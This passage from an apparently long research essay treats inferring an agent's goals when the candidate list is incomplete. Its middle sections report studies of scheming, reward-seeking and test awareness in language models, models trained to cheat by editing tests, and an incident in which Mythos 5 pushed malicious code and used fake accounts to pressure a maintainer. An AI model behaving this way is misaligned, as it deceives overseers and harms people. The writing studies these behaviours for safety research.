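| 50% in types 1 and 2, 10% in type 3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 50% in types 1 and 2, 5% in type 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| An unknown rate in each type, all values equally likely at first | 5.0% | 88% |

In type 1, the last version loses less belief because it learns from the results and soon predicts nearly as well as A. In type 3, its average prediction still starts at 50%, so the overstated reports count strongly in its favor.

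### A catch-all without numbers

Wenmackers and Romeijn are reluctant to give the catch-all a definite prior or definite predictions, because it covers every hypothesis that nobody has formulated and they see no basis for either. The philosopher Abner Shimony had already suggested in 1970 that its prior be left unspecified. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" comes in two forms.

The vocal form writes the catch-all's prior as an unknown $\tau$ and the probability it gives to the evidence $E$ as an unknown $x(E)$. If $P_0$ is the prior within the list, belief in A becomes

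$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{(1-\tau)\,P_0(A)\,P(E\mid A)}{(1-\tau)\sum_g P_0(g)\,P(E\mid g)+\tau\,x(E)}.$$

Nobody can calculate this value, but the ratio of A to B doesn't depend on the unknown terms. The silent form leaves out the catch-all and makes every statement conditional on the list, such as "if A or B is true, it is almost certainly A." Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent form for ordinary periods and the vocal form, which keeps the catch-all, for when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

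Either form would stop the investigator from claiming unconditional certainty in A. But the investigator can't use either to choose tests, because the EIG of a type 3 test depends on the same unknown terms. For the catch-all to influence that choice, the investigator has to assign it numbers, even if they are arbitrary.

The framework is more useful once somebody thinks of goal C. The investigator gives C some of the catch-all's prior and calculates how probable the old results would be if C were the goal. The type 1 results are equally probable under A and C, but the five type 3 results are 306 times as probable under C. If A and C have equal priors, the old results alone favor C by 306 to 1. By the same method, the food inspector's five positive results favor contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1.

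Giving a new hypothesis full credit for old results is risky, because someone may have designed it to fit them. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that all the versions proposed by Wenmackers and Romeijn lose the standard guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is on the list. An open-minded Bayesian's predictions may not do so even after the true hypothesis has joined the list, because an endless stream of false hypotheses can each fit the past perfectly and then predict wrongly. Sterkenburg and de Heide also question whether a prior with no definite value can limit how much belief a new hypothesis receives.

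Their solution limits the priors of new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had predicted the past only as well as the investigator's beliefs did at the time. The overstated reports that suggested C would then not count in its favor. Five more type 3 tests with the same outcome would put C ahead of A by a factor of 306, and nobody could have used those results to design C.

### A robot that learns less from what it cannot explain

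Roboticists have built a similar check into goal inference. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot has a list of features the person might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, but the list may omit the cup's distance from the person's body. If the person pushes the cup away from their body and this also moves it closer to the table, a robot without the check wrongly learns that the person wants the cup lower. Bobu and colleagues object that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is.

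Their robot estimates $\beta$, the number in the Boltzmann formula that measures how reliably someone pursues a goal. It calculates the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features as much as the actual push $u$ did, and sets

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose a person pushes in two dimensions with a force of 3 units downward and 4 sideways, and only the height of the cup is on the list. A downward push of 3 would have had the same effect on height, so $\hat\beta=2/(2(25-9))$, about 0.06. A push of the same total strength with 4.9 units downward gives about 1.0. A low value suggests that the person meant to correct something else, and the robot then changes its goal only slightly.

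To decide which values count as low, the researchers recorded corrections by 12 people, knowing what each person was trying to change. They then tested the method with 12 participants, who corrected either the height or the angle of the cup. In half of the tasks, the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list. The researchers measured regret, here the difference in features between the robot's path and the ideal one. When the feature was missing, the method led to significantly lower regret than trusting every push ($p=0.001$). When the feature was on the list, the difference was not significant ($p=0.9991$). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method, but didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

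*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, with a joint belief over the goal and $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ every goal predicts the same random behavior, so a demonstration that no goal explains leaves belief about the goal close to the prior. When there are two actions to choose from, random behavior means taking each half the time, which is also what the simplest catch-all predicts.

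Twelve people showed a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which was one of the goals on the robot's list of candidates, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in that goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not on the list, the robot's belief stayed spread over all the candidate goals at the lowest values of $\beta$.

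But the result changed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. A type 1 test of the coding agent has the same weakness, because goal A explains the behavior perfectly there. In type 3 tests, both goals favor accurate reports but three of the five reports are overstated, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero. The investigator would then lose confidence in both goals, but would first have to find type 3 tests, using one of the methods for exploring the agreement region, and run them.

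The 2020 paper suggests that more varied input can help, because each demonstration may fit some hypothesis even if no single hypothesis fits them all. Given all 12 demonstrations from the new starting position, the robot had lower confidence than it did for a goal on its list, because some of the paths were chosen without regard to the laptop.

$\beta$ can also be low even when the right goal is on the list. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula called for lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

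Other errors produce no warning because the behavior looks reasonable under a wrong goal. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy package without noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. They point out that a robot can easily detect a wrong assumption about the available options if the person does something it considers impossible. Otherwise, in the worst cases, it may infer the opposite of what it should.

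### Turning a diagnosis into new questions

The robots in these studies learn less from input they can't explain, but they don't ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a diagnosis of poor teaching to choose new questions. Its robot learns how much a person cares about each feature of a task, first from demonstrations and then by asking which of two paths the person prefers. The demonstrations can be misleading about some features, since people who are watching the laptop may neglect the distance to a bystander.

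An earlier method sorts the features into three groups, and the robot revises its beliefs about each:

- For features that the person taught well, it keeps what it learned.
- For features that the person neglected, it discards what it learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For features that seem irrelevant to the task, it assumes weights close to zero.

The robot then chooses questions using ordinary EIG. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so it favors pairs of paths that differ in them.

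In simulations of two household tasks, this method achieved 13.0% more reward than standard EIG after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. But if the robot wrongly labels a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards correct information and starts at a disadvantage.

In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs significantly improved what the robot learned from ten questions. Telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also improved learning significantly, and each change increased the benefit of the other. But the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test whether it could find the neglected features itself. In some simulations, focusing the person's attention helped at first but later hindered learning, because the answers no longer showed how to balance the neglected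 feature against the others.

After seeing three overstated reports in five tests, an investigator could similarly replace the shared 5% prediction with an unknown rate that depends on who reads the report and what the reader rewards, then use EIG to choose tests that vary those features. This would direct more tests to type 3 even if no one had thought of goal C. But Merker and colleagues assume that the relevant feature is already on the list. An investigator who had never recorded who reads the report would first have to notice that feature, perhaps by reading the three overstated reports.

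## Tests of language models' motives with an incomplete list

Researchers who test language models don't have to invent candidate goals from nothing, because arguments about training already suggest several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever parts of a network lead to well-rewarded behavior. A motive does well if it makes the model act in ways that get the motive selected, meaning that it still influences behavior in deployment. Three families of motive do this best:

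- **Fitness-seekers** pursue selection itself or a close cause of it, such as a high reward. Goal C in the coding example ("earn the grader's approval") belongs here.
- **Schemers** pursue something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power. They seek reward in training only as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing test cases and pleasing a reward model, that together earn a high reward.

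A fourth candidate is the motive the developers intended, such as following instructions. If the reward is flawed, a model with this motive earns less reward than a model with any of the others, because it passes up rewarded shortcuts.

### Why training doesn't separate them

In training, a fully competent model from any of the three families takes whatever action earns the most reward. The reward-seeker wants the reward, the schemer needs it to reach deployment, and the kludge has several drives that together lead to the same action. The model's behavior in training therefore doesn't change the odds among the three.

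There are conflicting arguments about the prior probability of scheming. Many long-term aims are possible, and any of them would make a model a schemer, which makes scheming more likely. But a schemer also has to work out that reward serves its aim, and training may favor wanting reward directly because that takes less reasoning. Real models don't earn the maximum reward, so their behavior in training may hold some evidence about their motives, but nobody knows how much.

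The families also split further. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want a high reward for the whole task from models that want each single action to earn a high return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Developers usually give language models one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, and the two motives produce the same behavior. A third kind of fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment and would give up reward to get it.

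An "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive, could expose some of these motives. A model that wants reward on the current task accepts if it believes the offer. A model that wants influence in deployment declines so that the developers will still deploy it, but a model with the intended motive also declines. An investigator who listed only "reward" and "the developers' intentions" would therefore count every refusal by an influence-seeker as evidence of good intentions. Redwood Research warns that developers who train away the reward-seekers they notice may end up with influence-seekers or schemers.

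### A mixture of drives as a candidate

A kludge is hard to put on the list because "a mixture of drives" predicts nothing until someone specifies which drives are active in which situations, and how strong they are. If each of three drives can be active or inactive in each of ten kinds of situation, there are $2^{30}$ possible mixtures, more than a billion, even ignoring the drives' strengths.

The investigator could instead treat the behavior in each type of situation as a separate unknown, as the most flexible catch-all does. This candidate could fit any results, but results from type 1 situations would then give no information about behavior in type 3. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges that its definition of a motive can describe any behavior, if each action in each context counts as a separate motive.

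A model could realistically have a mixture of motives. The post cites a model that Anthropic researchers studied, which cheated for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. The post also gives a reason to expect more general motives, which is that a model with only narrow drives gets less reward in an unfamiliar training task than one that works out what the task rewards. However, if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough.

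### Making the grader and the user disagree

Instead of waiting for a situation in which two motives diverge, researchers can create one by changing what the model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 experiments, describe the design:

1. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
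2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the target model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the score for the grader $G$ against the other party $D$ is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so they give the copies no behavior to imitate.

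The researchers needed two opposed parties because an earlier version of the test with only one party had failed. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not distinguish the motives.

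The table shows some of the gaps that Højmark and colleagues measured. For o3, the behavior was breaking a promise of honesty to complete a task, and the other party was OpenAI's leadership. For the other two models, the behavior was using a Python coding style, and the gaps are averages over three opposing parties. Redwood Research had trained versions of those two models that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests.

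| Model | Comparison | Gap toward the grader, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | early snapshot → late snapshot | 16 → 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | original → trained to cheat | 33 → 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | original → trained to cheat | 2 → 15 |

The researchers also tested coding style in four snapshots of o3 on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap toward the grader grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed little. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets.

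To validate the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on the other three main sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers think this copy had learned its motive weakly and that the original model already leaned toward the grader. They could tell that the method's answer was wrong only because they knew which party they had trained the copy to please.

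### What a third motive could explain

The gap compares two parties and can hide a third influence. Suppose that a model follows the grader in a share $g$ of runs and the leadership in a share $d$. In the remaining runs, some other motive makes it break the promise at a rate $m$, whatever the documents describe. The promise-breaking rates of the two copies are then

$$g+(1-g-d)\,m \quad\text{and}\quad d+(1-g-d)\,m,$$

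and the gap is $g-d$. The other motive cancels out.

In the early snapshot of o3, the rates were 40% and 24%. Under this simple model, a motive that ignores both parties could have governed 36% to 84% of the runs. In the late snapshot, with rates of 87% and 9%, the range is only 4% to 22%. Højmark and colleagues say they can't rule out a stronger influence that they didn't measure, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

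The gap also does not rule out other motives for following the grader. A schemer that wants to avoid modification would follow the grader too, and the study counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. An investigator would need to tell these motives apart to predict how the model behaves when no grader is present.

Fine-tuning can also have side effects. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. This may change the rates without changing the gap between them. The researchers argue that differences between the two parties' documents could bias the gap at a single snapshot, but could not explain why the gap grew from one snapshot to the next.

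### Replaying a cybersecurity incident

Investigators can also test explanations of something a model has already done. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure what the models could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

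Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. If it attacked only because of this belief, correcting the belief should have made it attack less. But UK AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The table compares this result and the model's answers to direct questions with three possible explanations.

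| Explanation | Attacks when told the target is real | Answer when asked whether an attack would harm real people |
|---|---|---|
| It sincerely thinks the people are simulated, but accepts correction | fewer | no, until corrected |
| It puts the task ahead of the harm | no change | yes |
| It doubts what it is told, and answers as it thinks the testers want | no change | yes |
| **Result** | **no change** | **often yes** |

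The results count against a simple mistake, but the other two explanations predict the same behavior in both tests, so repeating the replays would not distinguish between them. The people in the replays were simulated, so a model that doubted the instructions would have been right.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This advice doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because a model that can conclude on invalid grounds that its targets are simulated may do the same when they are real.

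### Awareness of being tested

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Most lists of candidate goals leave out awareness of being tested, although it can change an agent's behavior whatever its goal. Suppose the coding agent overstates 60% of its type 3 reports when it doesn't suspect a test and 5% when it does. If it suspects a test 90% of the time in tests and 10% of the time in deployment, it overstates 10.5% of these reports in tests and 54.5% in deployment. The chance of seeing no overstated reports in five type 3 tests would then be 57%, compared with 1% if it never suspected a test.

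Running more tests would only measure the 10.5% more precisely. Importance weights wouldn't help either, because every result still comes from a test.

In another evaluation, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two other Anthropic models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when prompted, all the models in the evaluation could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data. The institute therefore couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they recognized the test. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

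A model's awareness that it is being tested can reverse the result. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose to follow users' preferences because it expected graders to reward that choice. The choice alone would have looked like evidence against reward-seeking. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. They changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning on documents partly to avoid this problem, and found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned. More capable models might notice the change and hide their preferences.

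An investigator can account for an agent's awareness of being tested by giving each candidate goal two predictions, one for an agent that suspects a test and one for an agent that doesn't. The investigator must then estimate how often the agent suspects a test, which its written reasoning may not reveal. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding by Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

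### Whether one belief predicts a model's answers

Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people, so a model's answers and actions may not come from a single belief. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single belief explains both in simpler decisions. They measured how well one explanation predicts new responses rather than which of several explanations fits best.

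They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions about a single uncertain fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. They assumed that one number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they used the formula

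$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any pattern of responses. The researchers estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from the answers about likelihood and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

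For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 50% by chance. They explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation is random, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

Smolin and Wilder also checked for misfit by trying two more flexible versions of the formula, one with two hidden numbers instead of one and another with curved relationships. Neither predicted detectably better, which is some evidence that the simple version was not missing much. For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula without one area, or without one way of presenting the decision, and then tested it on what they had left out.

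An investigator could test a goal in the same way, by fitting it to some types of situation and using the fit to predict behavior in another. In the coding example, A would fail this test because it fits type 1 perfectly but predicts far too many shortcuts in type 2.

The study provides little evidence about goals, because many of its prompts told the model what to value, for example by specifying how bad each kind of error would be. It also tested single choices rather than long tasks. A model's beliefs also varied between runs. In a further experiment with two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for a case depended on which line of reasoning it had happened to generate first. A goal inferred from one run may therefore predict the rest of that run better than it predicts a new run.

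### When a goal may be the wrong description

All of these tests assume that it makes sense to describe a language model as having goals or beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are at best hard to establish, and that the evidence may not settle them. In one of their examples, a model that assesses loan applications was rewarded in training for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to deceive the monitor, or acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries of applicants of some nationalities.

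To tell these apart, they suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behavior adapts. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly skeptical, that suggests the whining is a learned response. Role-play is harder to interpret, because a model that lies in a fictional scenario may be following an instruction to play a deceptive character, without intending to mislead anyone.

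One reply relies on a philosophical view, which Smolin and Wilder describe, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The reply is convincing only if the attributed beliefs and desires predict behavior that the investigator did not use to choose them, since some combination of motives can always fit past behavior.

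In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) provide some evidence of this kind for preferences. They asked the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harmful acts was more severe. They used its answers to score every goal and every harm, then used the scores to predict whether the model would choose a harmful act to protect a goal. Simply adding the effects of the two scores explained over half of the variation across conflicts left out of the fitting.

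The way the researchers presented a conflict changed how often the model chose harm. In a fictional setting, the model refused more often, but the ranking of conflicts by risk stayed largely the same. The model chose harm more often when asked to act through a software tool instead of replying in text. When it had to discover the conflict for itself, the rate of harmful actions fell, mostly because many runs ended without a decision. A low rate of harm in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model prefers to refuse.

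A goal can also predict most of an agent's behavior but miss something else that consistently influences it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model had to reach a marked square in a grid. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. About 97% of the model's moves were still optimal for reaching the square, but 75% of the remaining moves were toward the key.

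## Dividing a test budget between estimation and criticism

Every test that checks whether any candidate fits is a test that the investigator can't use to separate the candidates. Statisticians treat these two tasks as stages of a cycle, which Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, calls Box's loop. Blei adapted it from work by George Box, including papers of 1976 and 1980. It has four steps:

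1. Write down a model of what might lie behind the data.
2. Fit the model, using the data to estimate whatever it leaves unknown.
3. Criticize the model by comparing its predictions with the data, looking for the important ways in which it fails.
4. Use the model if it is good enough for the purpose. Otherwise, revise it and return to step 2.

Blei mainly describes how to analyze existing data. Box also included the design of the next experiment, which an investigator of goals needs because no analysis of type 1 results would reveal that goal A is wrong. The investigator can use expected information gain (EIG) to choose tests for step 2 only, and needs another method for step 3.

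### Does criticism belong inside Bayesian updating?

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that criticism has to take place outside Bayesian updating, because updating divides belief among the listed models as if one of them were exactly true, while the scientist knows that none of them is. They say that adding "none of the above" to the list could substantially change belief in everything else, so it is not a minor technical fix.

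The scientist therefore has to compare the model's predictions with the data, which doesn't require a rival model. Around 1900, physicists could see that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had proposed relativity or quantum mechanics. Gelman and Shalizi describe an example from their own work, a model of American voting that assumed income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that it fit badly, so the researchers let the effect vary, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. They learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

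Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are important but thinks they should lead to Bayesian estimation of a larger model. Kruschke simulated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line. A check for curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, which would not reject the line. But when Kruschke added a curvature term to the model, the term was estimated at 0.23 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.26). This larger model had the same form as the one that generated the data. Kruschke then searched its errors for any odd pattern and designed a check around one, which gave a p-value of 0.032, so a motivated critic could have rejected the correct model.

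In their *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi accept that interpreting a check may be a kind of Bayesian inference. They ask how an AI could interpret one without a "homunculus", a little person inside who judges whether the simulated data look like the real data.

An investigator can use both approaches, first using a check to reject the shared prediction for type 3 and then estimating the true rate in a larger model. But both need type 3 results, which neither produces.

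### A budget for 60 tests

The following illustrative budget for the coding example sets the number of tests for each purpose directly instead of using the weights of a compound criterion.

| Block | Tests | How the investigator chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 10 | Highest EIG, which means type 1 |
| Random | 15 | Drawn from the deployment mix |
| Agreement region | 10 | Type 3, where A and B agree |
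| Kept back | 25 | Not chosen or run until the first three blocks are complete |

Ten type 1 tests are enough to tell A and B apart because the two goals differ so much on tests of that type. If one of them is the true goal, at least six of the ten results will favor it with probability 99.8%, and belief in it will then be at least 98.8%. Another 50 type 1 tests would barely help tell them apart.

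**Random tests.** If a type of situation makes up a share $s$ of deployment, $n$ random tests miss it altogether with probability $(1-s)^n$. For type 3, this is $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%. Random tests also limit how common an unexpected behavior can be. If it occurs in a share $r$ of deployment situations, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ tests is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

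If fifteen tests show no misfit, the misfit rate could therefore still be as high as about 20% (18% by the exact formula). The calculation assumes that the investigator can recognize the misfit in a single test. A single overstated report isn't clear evidence of misfit, since one in 20 is expected under either A or B.

**Agreement region.** Random tests alone are a weak check of type 3. An agent with goal C overstates reports in 12% of deployment situations, so 15 random tests would have a 15% chance of including no overstated report. The investigator can use the candidates' predictions to locate type 3 and run ten tests there. If the candidates' shared prediction of a 5% overstatement rate is right, the chance of three or more overstated reports is only 1.2%. That chance rises to 98.8% if the true rate is 60%, as under C, but it is only 62% for a true rate of 30% and 18% for a true rate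 of 15%. Ten tests can therefore reliably detect only a large error.

The last 25 tests are held in reserve until the investigator has a new goal to test. Nobody can calculate the best tests for a goal that isn't on the list yet, so this block is just large enough to repeat the two blocks that check for misfit: 15 random tests and ten in the region where the misfit appeared. Saving these tests is better than running them in advance and hiding the results, because the investigator can choose the situations after seeing what the new goal predicts.

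The block sizes depend on the example. If type 3 made up 1% of deployment, 15 random tests would miss it 86% of the time, and the agreement block would be the investigator's main protection. The investigator should mix the tests from the first three blocks, because otherwise a change in the agent's behavior during testing could look like a difference between types.

### What triggers a revision

Suppose the investigator runs the first 35 tests on an agent with goal C and gets typical results. The random block contains one type 1 test, 11 type 2 tests and three type 3 tests. The table combines all the results by type. The last two columns give the probability, under each candidate, of a result at least as improbable as the observed one.

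| Type | Shortcuts | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 of 11 | 100% | one in a billion |
| Type 2 | 2 of 11 | 1.0% | 22% |
| Type 3 | 8 of 13 | four in 100 million | four in 100 million |

A reasonable rule is to revise the list when every candidate fails in at least one type. With three types, the investigator can count a probability below 1.7% as a failure, so that a true candidate has at most a 5% chance of failing in any of them. Here, A fails in types 2 and 3, and B fails in types 1 and 3. The random block contributed independently, because A's error in type 2 would have been enough to reject A even without type 3.

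The rule ignores A's lead over B. With thousands of tests, it should also take account of the size of the error. Gelman and Shalizi point out that researchers already know their models are false. The purpose of a check is to learn how a model fails and whether the failure affects their conclusions. An investigator could therefore also require the error to change the predicted shortcut rate in deployment by some minimum, such as five percentage points.

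If no revision is needed, the investigator can use the remaining 25 tests for more random draws. Forty random tests without misfit would lower the upper bound on the misfit rate to about 7%.

### Why a new goal needs fresh data

After reading the overstated reports, the investigator might propose both C ("earn the grader's approval") and F ("make the tests pass, and exaggerate in every report"). F predicts the same behavior as C in types 1 and 3 but a shortcut rate of 60% in type 2. The old type 2 results favor C over F by 57 to 1. But if the investigator chose C's rate of 20% after seeing two shortcuts in 11 tests, the comparison is biased toward C.

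The kept-back tests remove this advantage. The 15 random tests would include about 11 of type 2, which would typically favor C over F by about 43 to 1. Six overstated reports in the ten type 3 tests would favor C over A and B by about 94,000 to 1. The type 3 tests wouldn't separate C from F, so an investigator who thinks of both goals should move some of them to type 2.

Fresh data become more important as the investigator tries more ideas. If they consider 20 wrong goals, and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting the old results by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fit. That goal has only a 5% chance of also fitting new results by luck. Replying to the statistician Stephen Senn, Gelman and Shalizi concede that choosing a model by its fit changes its statistical properties, and that they don't know how important this is. If the new goal fails on the kept-back results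 and the investigator revises it again, those results are no longer fresh, and the next version needs more tests.

Language models make it easy to generate many explanations of the same data. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D ($p=0.0006$), and the second found no significant relationship ($p=0.855$).

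The two results are less contradictory than they look. The second agent reported its estimate per single unit. Per 10 units, its 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was mainly less precise. But someone who read only one report could still misjudge how strong the evidence was.

Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis of old data usually adds plausible stories, and that only new experiments can eliminate them. A programming agent can run its code to see whether it works, but an agent that analyzes a health survey can't run a new survey. Fa and Culjak propose that every automated claim should come with the best available attempt to refute it, since an agent that can easily produce an analysis can just as easily look for weaknesses in it. Investigators of AI agents can usually run new tests, so they are in a good position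 to follow this advice. However, an experiment that sets A against B is adversarial toward only one of them. To put the prediction that A and B share at risk, the investigator has to test type 3.

### AUTO-PSYCH

Two systems from June 2026 use language models to run the whole loop on human subjects. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies how people judge which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. The system starts with four models based on the psychological literature and runs two nested loops.

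In the outer loop, a language model proposes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and a program selects about 32 of them by EIG. The system then publishes the experiment online and recruits 40 participants. In the inner loop, a "critic" agent proposes eight statistics on which the best current model might differ from the data, and compares the real values with simulated ones. A "theorist" agent then proposes new models based on the significant differences. After two rounds, the system adds the best model to the list of models. From the second experiment on, another theorist also adds at least one model before the system chooses the tests.

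The critic partly answers Gelman and Shalizi's question about the homunculus, because a language model selects which discrepancies to look for. But the critic uses a 5% threshold for each of its eight checks. If the checks were independent and exact, even a correct model would fail at least one of them 34% of the time.

To test the system, Prystawski and colleagues simulated participants who followed a model that was missing from the starting list. The missing model was either one of the four literature models or an "alien" rule that people would be unlikely to follow, such as judging sequences with more heads to be more random. They repeated each simulation five times. The system's best model was consistently closer to the true one than any model on the starting list. The system seemed to do better on the alien rules, perhaps because they are simple. Without the inner loop, it still sometimes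 improved on the starting models, but much less reliably.

The researchers then ran the system three times with real participants, with three experiments in each run. Every run produced a model that fit better than the starting models, though only slightly better in the third run. On the combined data, the best new model explained 83% of the explainable variation, compared with 70% for the best starting model. The new models also did better on data from the other runs. The researchers re-estimated the new models' parameters for this comparison, so it tested each model's form on new data but not its exact predictions.

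The three runs produced different explanations of what people are doing. In two, the winning models compare each sequence with a mental picture of a typical random sequence. In the third, the winning model weighs the evidence that a fair coin produced the sequence. Yet the winning models predict similar choices, with a typical difference of at most nine percentage points between any two. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that future experiments may distinguish between them.

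AUTO-PSYCH calculates EIG as if all the models on its list were equally likely, regardless of earlier results. This prevents a model that fits the early results best from making every test look uninformative, as happens when an investigator becomes certain of A. But pairs of sequences for which all the models predict the same choice still have an EIG of zero.

### AUTOCOG

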